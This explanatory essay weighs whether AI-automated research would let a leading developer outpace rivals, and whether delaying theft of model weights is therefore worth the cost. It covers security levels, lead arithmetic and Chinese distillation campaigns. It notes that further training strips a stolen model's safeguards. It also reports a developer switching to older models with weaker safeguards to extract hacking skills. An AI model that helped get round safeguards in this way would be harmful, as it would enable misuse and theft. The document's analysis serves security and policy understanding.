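# Whether AI-automated research would end catch-up by rivals and make delaying model theft worthwhile

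## Delaying theft, and how rivals catch up

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to their most capable models over the internet without giving customers the models themselves. Security specialists expect foreign intelligence services to try to steal these models, and have proposed expensive measures to prevent or delay theft. Sceptics doubt that delay is worth much, because rival developers have usually matched each new model within months without stealing it. Defenders of delay reply that AI systems have begun to do AI research, and that rivals may find it far harder to keep up with a developer whose models help build the next ones.

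### What a thief would take

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's outputs are good. The largest models have a trillion or more weights, which fit in a file of a few terabytes. Anyone who copies that file can run the model if they have suitable chips and a description of how the model's parts connect (its architecture). In late 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told the technology news site VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file".

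Model weights are far more expensive to produce than to use. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments) with a trained model. A thief avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, explained in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that a developer also cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines, and that a little further training removes the model's safeguards.

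Some motives for theft are stronger than others. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state could make money by selling access to a stolen model, since the original developer has more chips and lower costs. Banerjee also expects a thief to learn little from the weights about how to build the next model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that stolen weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability", while stolen know-how lets it build its own models. The motives Banerjee does not discount include misuse, for instance in mass surveillance or weapons development, and early access to a model that its developer has not released. Early access matters most to the dispute over delay, because an unreleased model may already be speeding up its developer's research.

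### Delay instead of prevention

RAND defined five security levels, one for each of five classes of attacker. Security Level 5 (SL5) could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at this level as the equivalent of 1,000 specialists working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion, with expertise well ahead of anything public. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Thiergart and colleagues are working to give AI companies the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

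Experts disagree about whether even SL5 would hold. Some experts RAND consulted thought the SL3 measures, designed against criminal groups and disloyal employees, would keep everyone out. Others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) takes a middle position, arguing that the most advanced states can break into almost any target but must choose among them because each operation takes substantial resources. One of its examples is the F-35 fighter. The US government had every reason to protect the designs, but China obtained many of them by attacking the less secure companies among the plane's many contractors.

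Employees are a further weakness. Nevo asked Rodriguez to imagine a company where 50 people can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 percent confident in each of them. The chance that none of them leaks the weights is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) collected the views of industry leaders, officials and researchers. Perhaps unsurprisingly, they ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by states first in importance, though no company can carry out such a strategy by itself.

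A defender who doubts that it can prevent a capable state from copying its weights can still try to postpone the copying, which is called theft delay. Thiergart and colleagues include a simple example in their draft, a physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclosure that holds the weights. If the file is two terabytes and an attacker who has beaten every other defence can send out 100 kilobytes a second, copying it takes about 230 days. The attacker still gets the whole file eventually, unless someone notices first. It therefore makes sense to measure such a defence by the probability that it holds for a given period, such as an 80 percent chance that nobody has copied the weights after a year.

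Some specialists are more optimistic. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage uses the label "security doomer" for people who think that states will steal AI systems whatever companies do, or that preventing theft would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He concedes that companies will probably fail to keep most of their research ideas secret. He is more hopeful about protecting model weights, because the file is large and almost nobody, even inside the company, needs to handle it directly.

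### The catch-up critique

A fast follower is a developer that reaches the leader's level soon afterwards, and at lower cost, by building on what the leader has shown or sold. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* describes the usual cycle, in which a leading laboratory puts an advance into a product and other laboratories identify what changed, reverse-engineer it and reproduce it in their own models. Followers can also train a model on the leader's outputs (distillation) and hire people who know how the leader works. A spillover is any such route by which an advance reaches followers without their rediscovering it.

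Developers that reach a given level of performance later also need less computing power to do it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Followers need this reduction because they tend to spend less on computing. In 2025, for example, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

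If rivals catch up anyway, a theft gives them only a temporary gain. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, made an early version of this point in 2023, telling VentureBeat it was "too late" to worry about leaks because open developers were catching up so quickly. Banerjee argues that if open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only a couple of months behind, the leader's weights are worth little more to a buyer than the free ones.

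Delaying a theft protects a leader's advantage only until the rival would have caught up anyway. Suppose a leader finishes a model on 1 January and a rival would build an equal one by 1 July without stealing anything. A theft on 1 January saves the rival six months, the most any theft could save. A theft on 1 February saves five months, and a theft on 1 May saves two. Security that delays the theft from February to May therefore protects three months of the leader's advantage. Delaying it another two years would protect only two more months, because from July onwards the rival has no use for the stolen model. In general, if the rival needs L months to catch up and steals the model after t months, the theft saves it L − t months, or nothing once t exceeds L.

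A realistic value for L is six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* says open models have lagged closed ones by roughly that much for several years, and more recent estimates are of the same order.

The critique is about competition between developers, and it applies less to other reasons for guarding weights. In August 2024, Rodriguez asked Nevo whether stolen weights lose their value as newer models overtake them. Nevo answered that this depends on the thief's purpose. A model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after a better one appears. He added that a theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. That is harder to believe now of general capability, since even a state with no strong AI developer of its own can download a model that is only months behind the leaders.

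The arithmetic for competition between developers holds only if the rival continues to need about six months to catch up and a month of advantage is worth about as much in the future as it is today.

### Two ways to measure a lead

People who argue about whether followers are keeping up often measure different things. A calendar lead is the number of months the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A capability lead is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at the same moment.

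The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of model capability. It reported that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 index points. Eight points is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, and its GPT-5.5, released the following April.

The two measures move together only while the pace of progress stays the same. Suppose, with round numbers, that the leader gains 2 points a month and the follower reaches each level four months later. The follower is then 8 points behind. Now let research become three times as fast, so that the leader gains 6 points a month. What happens to the gap depends on how the follower responds:

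| Leader's pace | What the follower manages | Calendar lead | Capability lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points a month | Stays four months behind | 4 months | 8 points |
| 6 points a month | Stays four months behind | 4 months | 24 points |
| 6 points a month | Stays 8 points behind | 40 days | 8 points |

In the middle row, the follower is keeping up exactly as before if the gap is measured in months, but it is three times as far behind if the gap is measured in capability. The catch-up critique uses months. The capability gap may matter more to a company or government worried about what a rival can do, although 24 points are not necessarily three times as useful as 8, since that depends on what the extra capability is good for.

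### The argument for delay in five premises

Automated AI research means AI systems doing some or all of the work of designing, testing and training better AI systems. A research-capable model is good enough at this work to noticeably speed up the developer that runs it. Thiergart and colleagues name a laboratory approaching full automation of its research as a primary use case for SL5. They expect a leading model's value at that stage to come more from internal research than from serving customers. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* explains that progress might then be much faster because, shortly after full automation, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

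Banerjee sees modest value in stolen weights, except when the model can speed up AI research. He imagines that OpenAI is internally using a GPT-8 that makes its AI research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could use it to speed up its own research by the same factor, and a lagging country might leap ahead. At that speed, a six-month lead equals 30 months of progress at the old pace. The critic's "six months at most" is still correct, but losing six months would mean losing much more progress than before.

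The argument that automated research makes theft delay worthwhile has five premises:

1. The leader's models speed up its research.
2. The leader gains more from this than its followers do.
3. The leader's capability lead therefore grows faster than spillovers close it.
4. Stolen weights would carry the speed-up to the thief.
5. Delay keeps the speed-up from the thief while it matters.

People who expect followers to keep up mostly attack premises 2 and 3. In a forum post, Parker Whitfill supposes that OpenAI's GPT-6 trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and take the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks how OpenAI would prevent this, legally or technically. Replies to the post defend premise 2. A leader could keep its best models for internal use and sell weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much outsiders can use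 its models, which would hamper them if automated research needs a lot of computing.

Other sceptics dispute premise 1. They argue that AI contributes less to research than its developers think, or that chips and experiments soon limit progress however many automated researchers are available. If the speed-up is small, a leader has little extra progress to protect, and the ordinary critique applies unchanged.

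The last two premises concern theft itself, and someone can believe that leads will grow and still reject them. Against premise 4, one can object that a thief with few chips could not run enough copies of the model to gain much, or that the weights are of limited use without the leader's know-how. Leopold Aschenbrenner wants strict security, but he lends some support to the objection about know-how in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where he argues that research secrets need the highest protection years before weights do. Brundage's "security doomers" reject premise 5 because they expect a determined state to get the weights early whatever the defender does.

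Defenders of delay dispute two assumptions behind the critic's arithmetic, that catch-up will take as long as it did before and that a month of lead will be worth no more than it is now. They also question whether the record of rivals matching released models is the right evidence. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues that the main danger lies in models that a company uses internally but has not put on sale. Rivals cannot buy access to such a model or train on its outputs, so theft may be the quickest way to get its help. One person who answered Whitfill thought someone would probably steal the weights, and that the leader's advantage could break down as a result.

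## The case that automated research makes a lead grow

### A temporary lead that might last

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the best models at step-by-step reasoning. The release raised doubts about American limits on chip exports, which were supposed to hold Chinese developers back. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the limits in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. His essay contains a much-quoted version of the idea that a lead in AI could help the leader pull further ahead.

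Amodei thought that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He expected several American companies to have the chips. If China got them too, both countries would have such AI; otherwise only the United States and its allies would, at least for a while. Because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

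He hedged this heavily. He called it "unclear" whether the one-sided world would last, saw "at least the possibility" of a durable advantage, and wrote only that America and its allies "might" take a long-lasting lead.

Amodei accepted that rivals were close at the time. He thought the model underlying R1 was about as good as American models seven to ten months older. The training that turns such a model into a good reasoner was so new, he explained, that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to compete. He expected this to end quickly once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Followers have kept up better than that suggests, since the four-month gap that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models dates from more than a year after the essay.

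In *Dario Amodei*, an interview from early 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind kept swapping places at the top if coding models made their developers so much more productive. Amodei answered that the advantage was "gradually growing" from a low base, like a snowball. He guessed that coding models now made AI development 15 to 20 percent faster overall, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. A company that works 5 percent faster than an otherwise equal rival gains about two and a half weeks in a year, which other differences between companies can easily obscure. At 20 percent it gains about ten weeks. Amodei also admitted that Anthropic could not fully stop competitors from using its models, so rivals were getting some of the speed-up too.

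This answer is reasonable but hard to test, because a lead that has just begun to grow looks much like one that will never grow when seen from outside.

### From chips to successors

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper about competition between the United States and China, explains in more detail how a lead would compound. The argument starts with chips. American companies and their partners make the best ones, and the US government restricts their sale to China. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans that found Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

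Developers need chips for research as well as for the final training run, because researchers find better training methods by trying many ideas, and each trial uses chips. A developer with more chips can run more trials and should therefore find more improvements, each of which gets more out of every chip the developer owns. For this reason Anthropic rejects the idea that clever methods can make up for a shortage of chips, and calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute".

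Suppose a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and discovers a method that makes training twice as efficient. If the follower learns the method too, the leader still has ten times as much effective computing power. If the follower doesn't learn it, the leader has twenty times as much, and can use the larger advantage to look for the next method. So even in Anthropic's account, chips produce a growing lead only if the resulting discoveries do not spread too quickly.

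In the last step, models take over more of the research and help build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, another paper from 2026, describes a possible endpoint in which AI systems design their successors without human help, and the pace of progress depends on how much computing power they have and how quickly they find more efficient methods. At present, a developer with few chips can compensate to some extent by hiring excellent researchers, and Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent. Once the researchers are programs running on chips, a developer with ten times the chips could also have roughly ten times the research staff.

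Anthropic calls fully autonomous self-improvement "not inevitable" and says several things could prevent it, including a shortage of chips or electricity, or models remaining unable to judge which problems are worth pursuing. The company also faces a smaller obstacle, because its model Claude now writes so much code that human review has become a bottleneck.

In the *2028* paper, Anthropic estimates that American models are at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and says that "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". In its optimistic scenario, China has no models comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and the lead is still growing.

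Anthropic says this outcome depends on government policy. It wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking machines, including an end to smuggling and to Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in foreign data centres. It also wants action against Chinese companies that use fraudulent accounts to distil American models. Its other proposal, promoting exports of American AI, has more to do with market share than model capability. Without such policies, Anthropic expects Chinese developers to be only a few months behind in 2028, partly because they would still be using American models in their own research. It therefore does not claim that automated research alone would leave followers behind.

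The paper gives no calculation for the 12 to 24 months. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, breaks down a similar figure in a 2026 report. It puts the current American lead over China at about eight months, which it attributes to the United States having roughly ten times the computing power. Stopping distillation could add about seven months, according to an estimate from the American AI industry, and tighter chip controls could add several more. IFP thinks the lead could exceed two years in the best case.

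The first two of these figures add up to 15 months without any compounding from automated research. A lead of 12 to 24 months in 2028 could result just from China having fewer chips and less access to American models, so it would not be good evidence that leads compound.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It sells access to closed models, and the policies would hinder competing Chinese developers, whose models are often cheaper or free to download. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a related complaint from critics including David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration. They argue that scrutiny of open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release models. These are good reasons to treat the size of the promised lead as an advocate's estimate, though they don't make the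 argument about chips and experiments wrong.

### Which feedback loops favour the leader

Anthropic's argument combines gains from better software with gains from more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, separate the two, and conclude that who benefits from automated research depends on which parts of AI development it speeds up. They work at Forethought, a research organisation, and distinguish three feedback loops:

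- **Software.** AI systems improve training methods, data and other software, which produces better AI systems. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months, although improvements to an existing model can be much quicker.
- **Chip technology.** AI systems do the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Factories then need many months to adopt the new technology and produce large numbers of chips.
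- **Chip production.** AI systems and robots build and run the factories, a process in which each new plant takes years.

They expect AI to automate software research first, because it happens entirely on computers and AI companies can observe their own work. Later feedback loops would add to earlier ones. The table gives their rough odds that progress would keep accelerating at each stage, which depends on whether doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. The odds don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war.

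| What AI has automated | Odds of acceleration | Who would probably hold power |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | About 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| Software and chip research | About 75% | The United States and chipmaking partners such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
| Software, chip research and chip production | About 90% | Many countries, including China and the Gulf states |

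A leader has most to gain from the software loop because it is the quickest of the three and a developer can run it on chips it already owns, without waiting for suppliers. Davidson and colleagues think the resulting burst of progress, if it is large enough, could concentrate power in one country or even one company.

China may do well if progress depends on building factories, because industrial strength then matters more. A country with a strong industrial base and permissive regulation could expand chip production quickly, even if it started with worse software. So the kinds of automated research most likely to accelerate also spread power most widely, while the kind that would most favour today's leaders has, on these estimates, about an even chance of accelerating.

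Davidson and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, in which software progress speeds up and then slows after improving effective computing power about a thousandfold. They consider this gain comparable to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A leader that kept all the progress to itself would be one large generation ahead when the burst ended. Further progress would then have to wait for more or better chips, which would presumably give followers time to close some of the gap.

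### Why the best research models might stay in-house

People who expect leads to grow often expect developers to stop selling access to the models that are most useful for AI research.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives two reasons why a company might keep such a model to itself. The model could do the work of AI researchers, who are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive employees, so it might earn the company more if used internally than if sold. Withholding the model would also deny it to competitors. Stix and colleagues foresee a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the developers furthest ahead are best placed to extend their lead.

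Limited computing power is another reason. Chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If so, customers would have to pay a great deal to make selling them the computing worthwhile. IFP reports that leading AI companies already use more of their computing power to develop new models than to serve customers.

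Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The most common argument for secrecy, raised in 12 interviews, was that a release would help competitors.

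The interviews are better evidence of which reasons people find convincing than of what companies will do. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the interviewers recruited many of them because they had already worked on self-improving AI or related subjects.

Past behaviour is not much more informative. Stix and colleagues point out that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. But OpenAI said it used that time for safety research and testing, so the delay does not show that it was trying to keep a research tool from its rivals. Safe Superintelligence is a clearer case. The company plans to offer only one product, a safe superintelligence, and Stix and colleagues infer that it will probably keep everything it builds before then to itself.

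The main argument on the other side is that companies face financial pressure to release models, which came up in ten of the interviews. The founder of a startup told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that investors want to see growing revenue. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* says that withholding the latest models would probably destroy the revenue from selling access to them, but suggests that a company could instead earn money by using its best model to build software that nobody else could match.

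One of the researchers expected companies to compromise by training a large model, keeping it for themselves, and distilling it into cheaper models for customers. A developer could also use each new model privately for a few months before releasing it. Competitors would then always be working with the previous model, and their disadvantage would grow if each generation sped up research more than the last.

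### Why followers might turn to theft

If the leader keeps its best research model in-house, competitors cannot buy access to it or distil it. They can try to build an equivalent, but that takes experiments, and a follower with fewer chips and weaker research models would run them more slowly. Stealing the weights would then be the fastest way to catch up.

IFP expects that if an American company trains a model that can fully automate AI research, foreign adversaries will make stealing its weights a priority, because they could use the model to train successors of their own. IFP therefore lists protecting the weights, along with chip controls and measures against distillation, as a way to ensure that China "cannot quickly erase the US lead". Neither Amodei's essay nor the policy proposals in Anthropic's *2028* paper address this possibility, although a model that gave the US a large lead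 would be an obvious target.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much without the know-how behind it. He worried far more about the theft of an automated AI researcher just before progress accelerated sharply. He argued that China could immediately use the stolen model for AI research, even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". The plot of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* depends on a theft of this kind.

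Aschenbrenner thought that even if the United States stayed slightly ahead by moving faster in other ways, a slight lead would not be enough. A developer with a lead of one or two years could, for example, spend an extra six months making its systems safe, but it would be under severe pressure to keep going if its lead were only one or two months. He also argued that China might win with equal models, because it could build power plants and data centres faster.

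He and Anthropic disagree on this last point. Anthropic expects Chinese developers to remain short of chips for years if export controls hold. In that case, a Chinese developer that stole an automated researcher could run far fewer copies than the American company that built it. The theft would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

The argument for delaying theft also depends on how well the leader keeps its research methods secret. A follower that hired the leader's researchers or stole their ideas could train an equivalent model itself. Aschenbrenner considered leaked ideas the most likely way for China to stay competitive. In 2024 he predicted that, unless these secrets leaked, a few American laboratories would pull far ahead within a couple of years. The small gap that Epoch AI measured in early 2026 could mean that the secrets leaked, or that followers can work out most of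 them independently.

If the leader protected both its models and its methods, foreign intelligence services would have a stronger reason to try to steal the weights. Even the most capable states can run only a limited number of major operations, and stealing the weights may not be worth one of them as long as a state's companies can buy access to the best models or distil them. Theft becomes much more attractive once those companies have no other quick way to get a model that is speeding up its developer's research.

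## The case that followers keep up anyway

### Using the leader's model to build the next one

The economist Parker Whitfill responded to arguments like Amodei's by objecting that a follower could use OpenAI's GPT-8 to build GPT-9 and take the lead. Taking the lead requires an extra assumption, because OpenAI can use GPT-8 too and will probably have it weeks or months before its customers do. If OpenAI also has more chips, it should reach GPT-9 first, unless the follower has something OpenAI lacks, such as a better idea. But the objection works even if the follower never takes the lead, because OpenAI's lead has not compounded if the follower reaches GPT-9 soon after it and at a fraction of the cost.

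The remedies people suggested in reply to Whitfill, such as limiting outsiders' use or selling only weaker models, would cost the leader revenue. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* explains that American developers spend billions on computing power for training and try to earn it back from subscriptions and from programmers who pay to connect their software to the models. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert doubts that any leading developer will soon risk giving up the programmers' business.

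Usage limits would most restrict the leader's best customers, and a follower can evade the limits by opening more accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, warned in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) that many possible countermeasures would also flag honest users.

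Selling a weaker model slows followers only if competitors do the same. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attempt by Zhipu, a Chinese developer known abroad as Z.ai, to train a model on the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, and Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's top model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. A leader that withholds its best model may therefore lose customers to a competitor without depriving followers of much.

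Governments could force all developers to withhold their models at the same time. In 2026 the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and later lifted them. In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) thinks the controls would probably have stopped Chinese developers from training on the models' outputs, but only because the controls effectively kept everyone from using the models.

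Lawsuits are not a promising alternative. According to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), American companies have lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Partial technical defenses are easier to adopt. OpenAI, for example, hides its models' full reasoning so that competitors cannot train on it, while customers still get the answers.

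### Three routes for a developer with few chips

In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI considers how a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could compete by using that power more efficiently. The developer could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or use the leaders' models, for example by buying access to them. Each approach closes the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leaders.

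A follower could pass the leader only by inventing better methods, since the other two routes depend on what the leader has already done. Having few chips can encourage invention. DeepSeek, for example, came up with a memory-saving model design called MLA and a training method called GRPO that uses less compute. A developer with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails.

However, a developer with few chips can test fewer new ideas, and some inventions favour large developers. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings greater savings when more computing power goes into training. The leaders can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for local prices. Epoch AI concludes that the leaders will, if anything, innovate faster.

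Rivals can copy a result quickly, partly because they know it is possible once it has been published. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI very roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power OpenAI used for o1.

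But a follower that learns a new method on the day of a rival's release still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it. The leaders keep improving meanwhile, and they can copy from followers too, especially those that publish their work. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing their own research.

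Using the leaders' models looks like the most valuable of the three. Epoch AI guesses that training on their outputs could make a follower's computing power go several times as far. A fourfold gain, for instance, would shrink a tenfold disadvantage to two and a half. Epoch AI still doubts that followers can fully make up for having a tenth of the chips, but the catch-up critique only needs them to stay no more than a few months behind.

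### What distillation transfers

To distil a rival's language model, a developer sends it many prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In the more exact form of distillation that Google researchers introduced in 2015, the student model learns the probabilities that the teacher model assigns to different outputs. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal enough information for that, so rivals have to train on the text of the answers.

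Developers train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict an enormous amount of text, then learns to imitate examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American security think tank CNAS, explains how a rival's model can help throughout this process by writing training examples, showing its reasoning for the new model to imitate, removing errors from existing data, and grading the new model's attempts.

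A developer that distils a model gets much less than a thief who copies its weights. The developer needs a good model of its own to train, and it gets an imitation of the behaviour it sampled. Toner told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace parts of a developer's training but "cannot be used to 'steal' an AI model wholesale".

But distillation doesn't require breaking into the leader's systems, so defences around the weights don't stop it. The leader's chips also generate the training data, which frees the follower's chips for other work. CNAS adds that once one Chinese developer has gained an ability this way, others can distil it from that developer's model instead of the American original.

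Some measurements come from DeepSeek, which trained several smaller models on the outputs of R1. The table gives the scores Epoch AI reports for R1 and two of the smaller models on tests of competition mathematics (MATH) and graduate-level science (GPQA).

| Model | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 83.9% | 33.8% |

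The larger student came close to its teacher in mathematics but fell further behind in science, where the smallest student scored less than half as high as its teacher. Distilled models may also do better on popular tests than in general use, because developers can choose prompts that resemble the tests. A follower's progress on benchmarks could therefore overstate how much it has learned from the leader.

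Distillation contributes least to reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. Generating these attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that reinforcement learning now produces the large gains in ability. Training on another model's answers gives a useful start, but the hard part is building varied practice problems and reliable ways to check solutions. DeepSeek showed that even this start is optional by training a version of R1 with reinforcement learning alone, although the process was less efficient and the resulting model was somewhat odd.

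### The campaigns of 2026

Of the three developers that Anthropic accused in February, MiniMax accounted for over 13 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, but that DeepSeek's exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model.

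In June Anthropic wrote to American lawmakers about a larger campaign by operators linked to Alibaba, with 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks. By September it had attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese developers, and Anthropic gave counts for five of them:

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
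| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July is about 80 times its February total, so Lambert's reason for dismissing its use of Claude no longer applies. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed for the earlier campaigns, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. For comparison, CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek used 6.4 billion tokens for all of R1's supervised fine-tuning.

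These totals don't measure how much useful training data each company got. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot did this almost 300,000 times in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

A grey market makes such campaigns cheap. Resellers open accounts with false identities and sell Chinese customers access to American models, often at what Uren says is 70 to 90 percent below the official price. Students, professors and programmers buy this access too, and some resellers sell records of their customers' conversations to AI developers. Anthropic found that SenseTime had bought such records and that MiniMax ran its own reselling service through a shell company. Uren doubts that the US government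 can shut the market down, because ordinary demand would keep it profitable even if no developer were distilling.

### How much Chinese progress distillation explains

American security agencies have made the strongest claim. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of six Chinese companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

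Scale is weak evidence of importance when access is so cheap. Some details of the advisory are also doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1, so it could have contributed only to later versions. The agencies also write that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had much influence on K3.

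CNAS makes a more careful case, arguing that capable companies in a fiercely competitive market are putting a lot of effort into distillation, which would be a remarkable mistake if it did not help them. CNAS also notes that China has few equivalents of the American firms that hire experts to write training data, so its developers may depend on American models for it. Anthropic adds that distillation brought significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected.

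CNAS concedes that nobody outside the companies can measure the effect of distillation. A direct test would mean training a Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the matter. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, but that pattern would fit either developers distilling the skills that are easiest to extract or developers concentrating on the skills that customers pay for.

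Several specialists think distillation helps but isn't decisive. Toner doubts it is the main reason Chinese developers can follow so closely, and stresses that their researchers are innovative. Lambert expects its importance to keep declining as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance. He also notes that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that good open-weight models can replace Claude or GPT as teachers.

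If American companies cut off access, the Zyphra researcher expects that Chinese developers could hire experts in China to write the missing data. The researcher says Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs because this is much cheaper than paying people. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after visits to most of the leading Chinese laboratories, reports that one team had tried Chinese data suppliers and found their work poor. The essay still predicts only a temporary setback, because other companies could easily start supplying data. It also suggests that companies with plenty of user data have less need to distil, but this now looks doubtful because Alibaba, one such company, ran the largest known distillation campaign.

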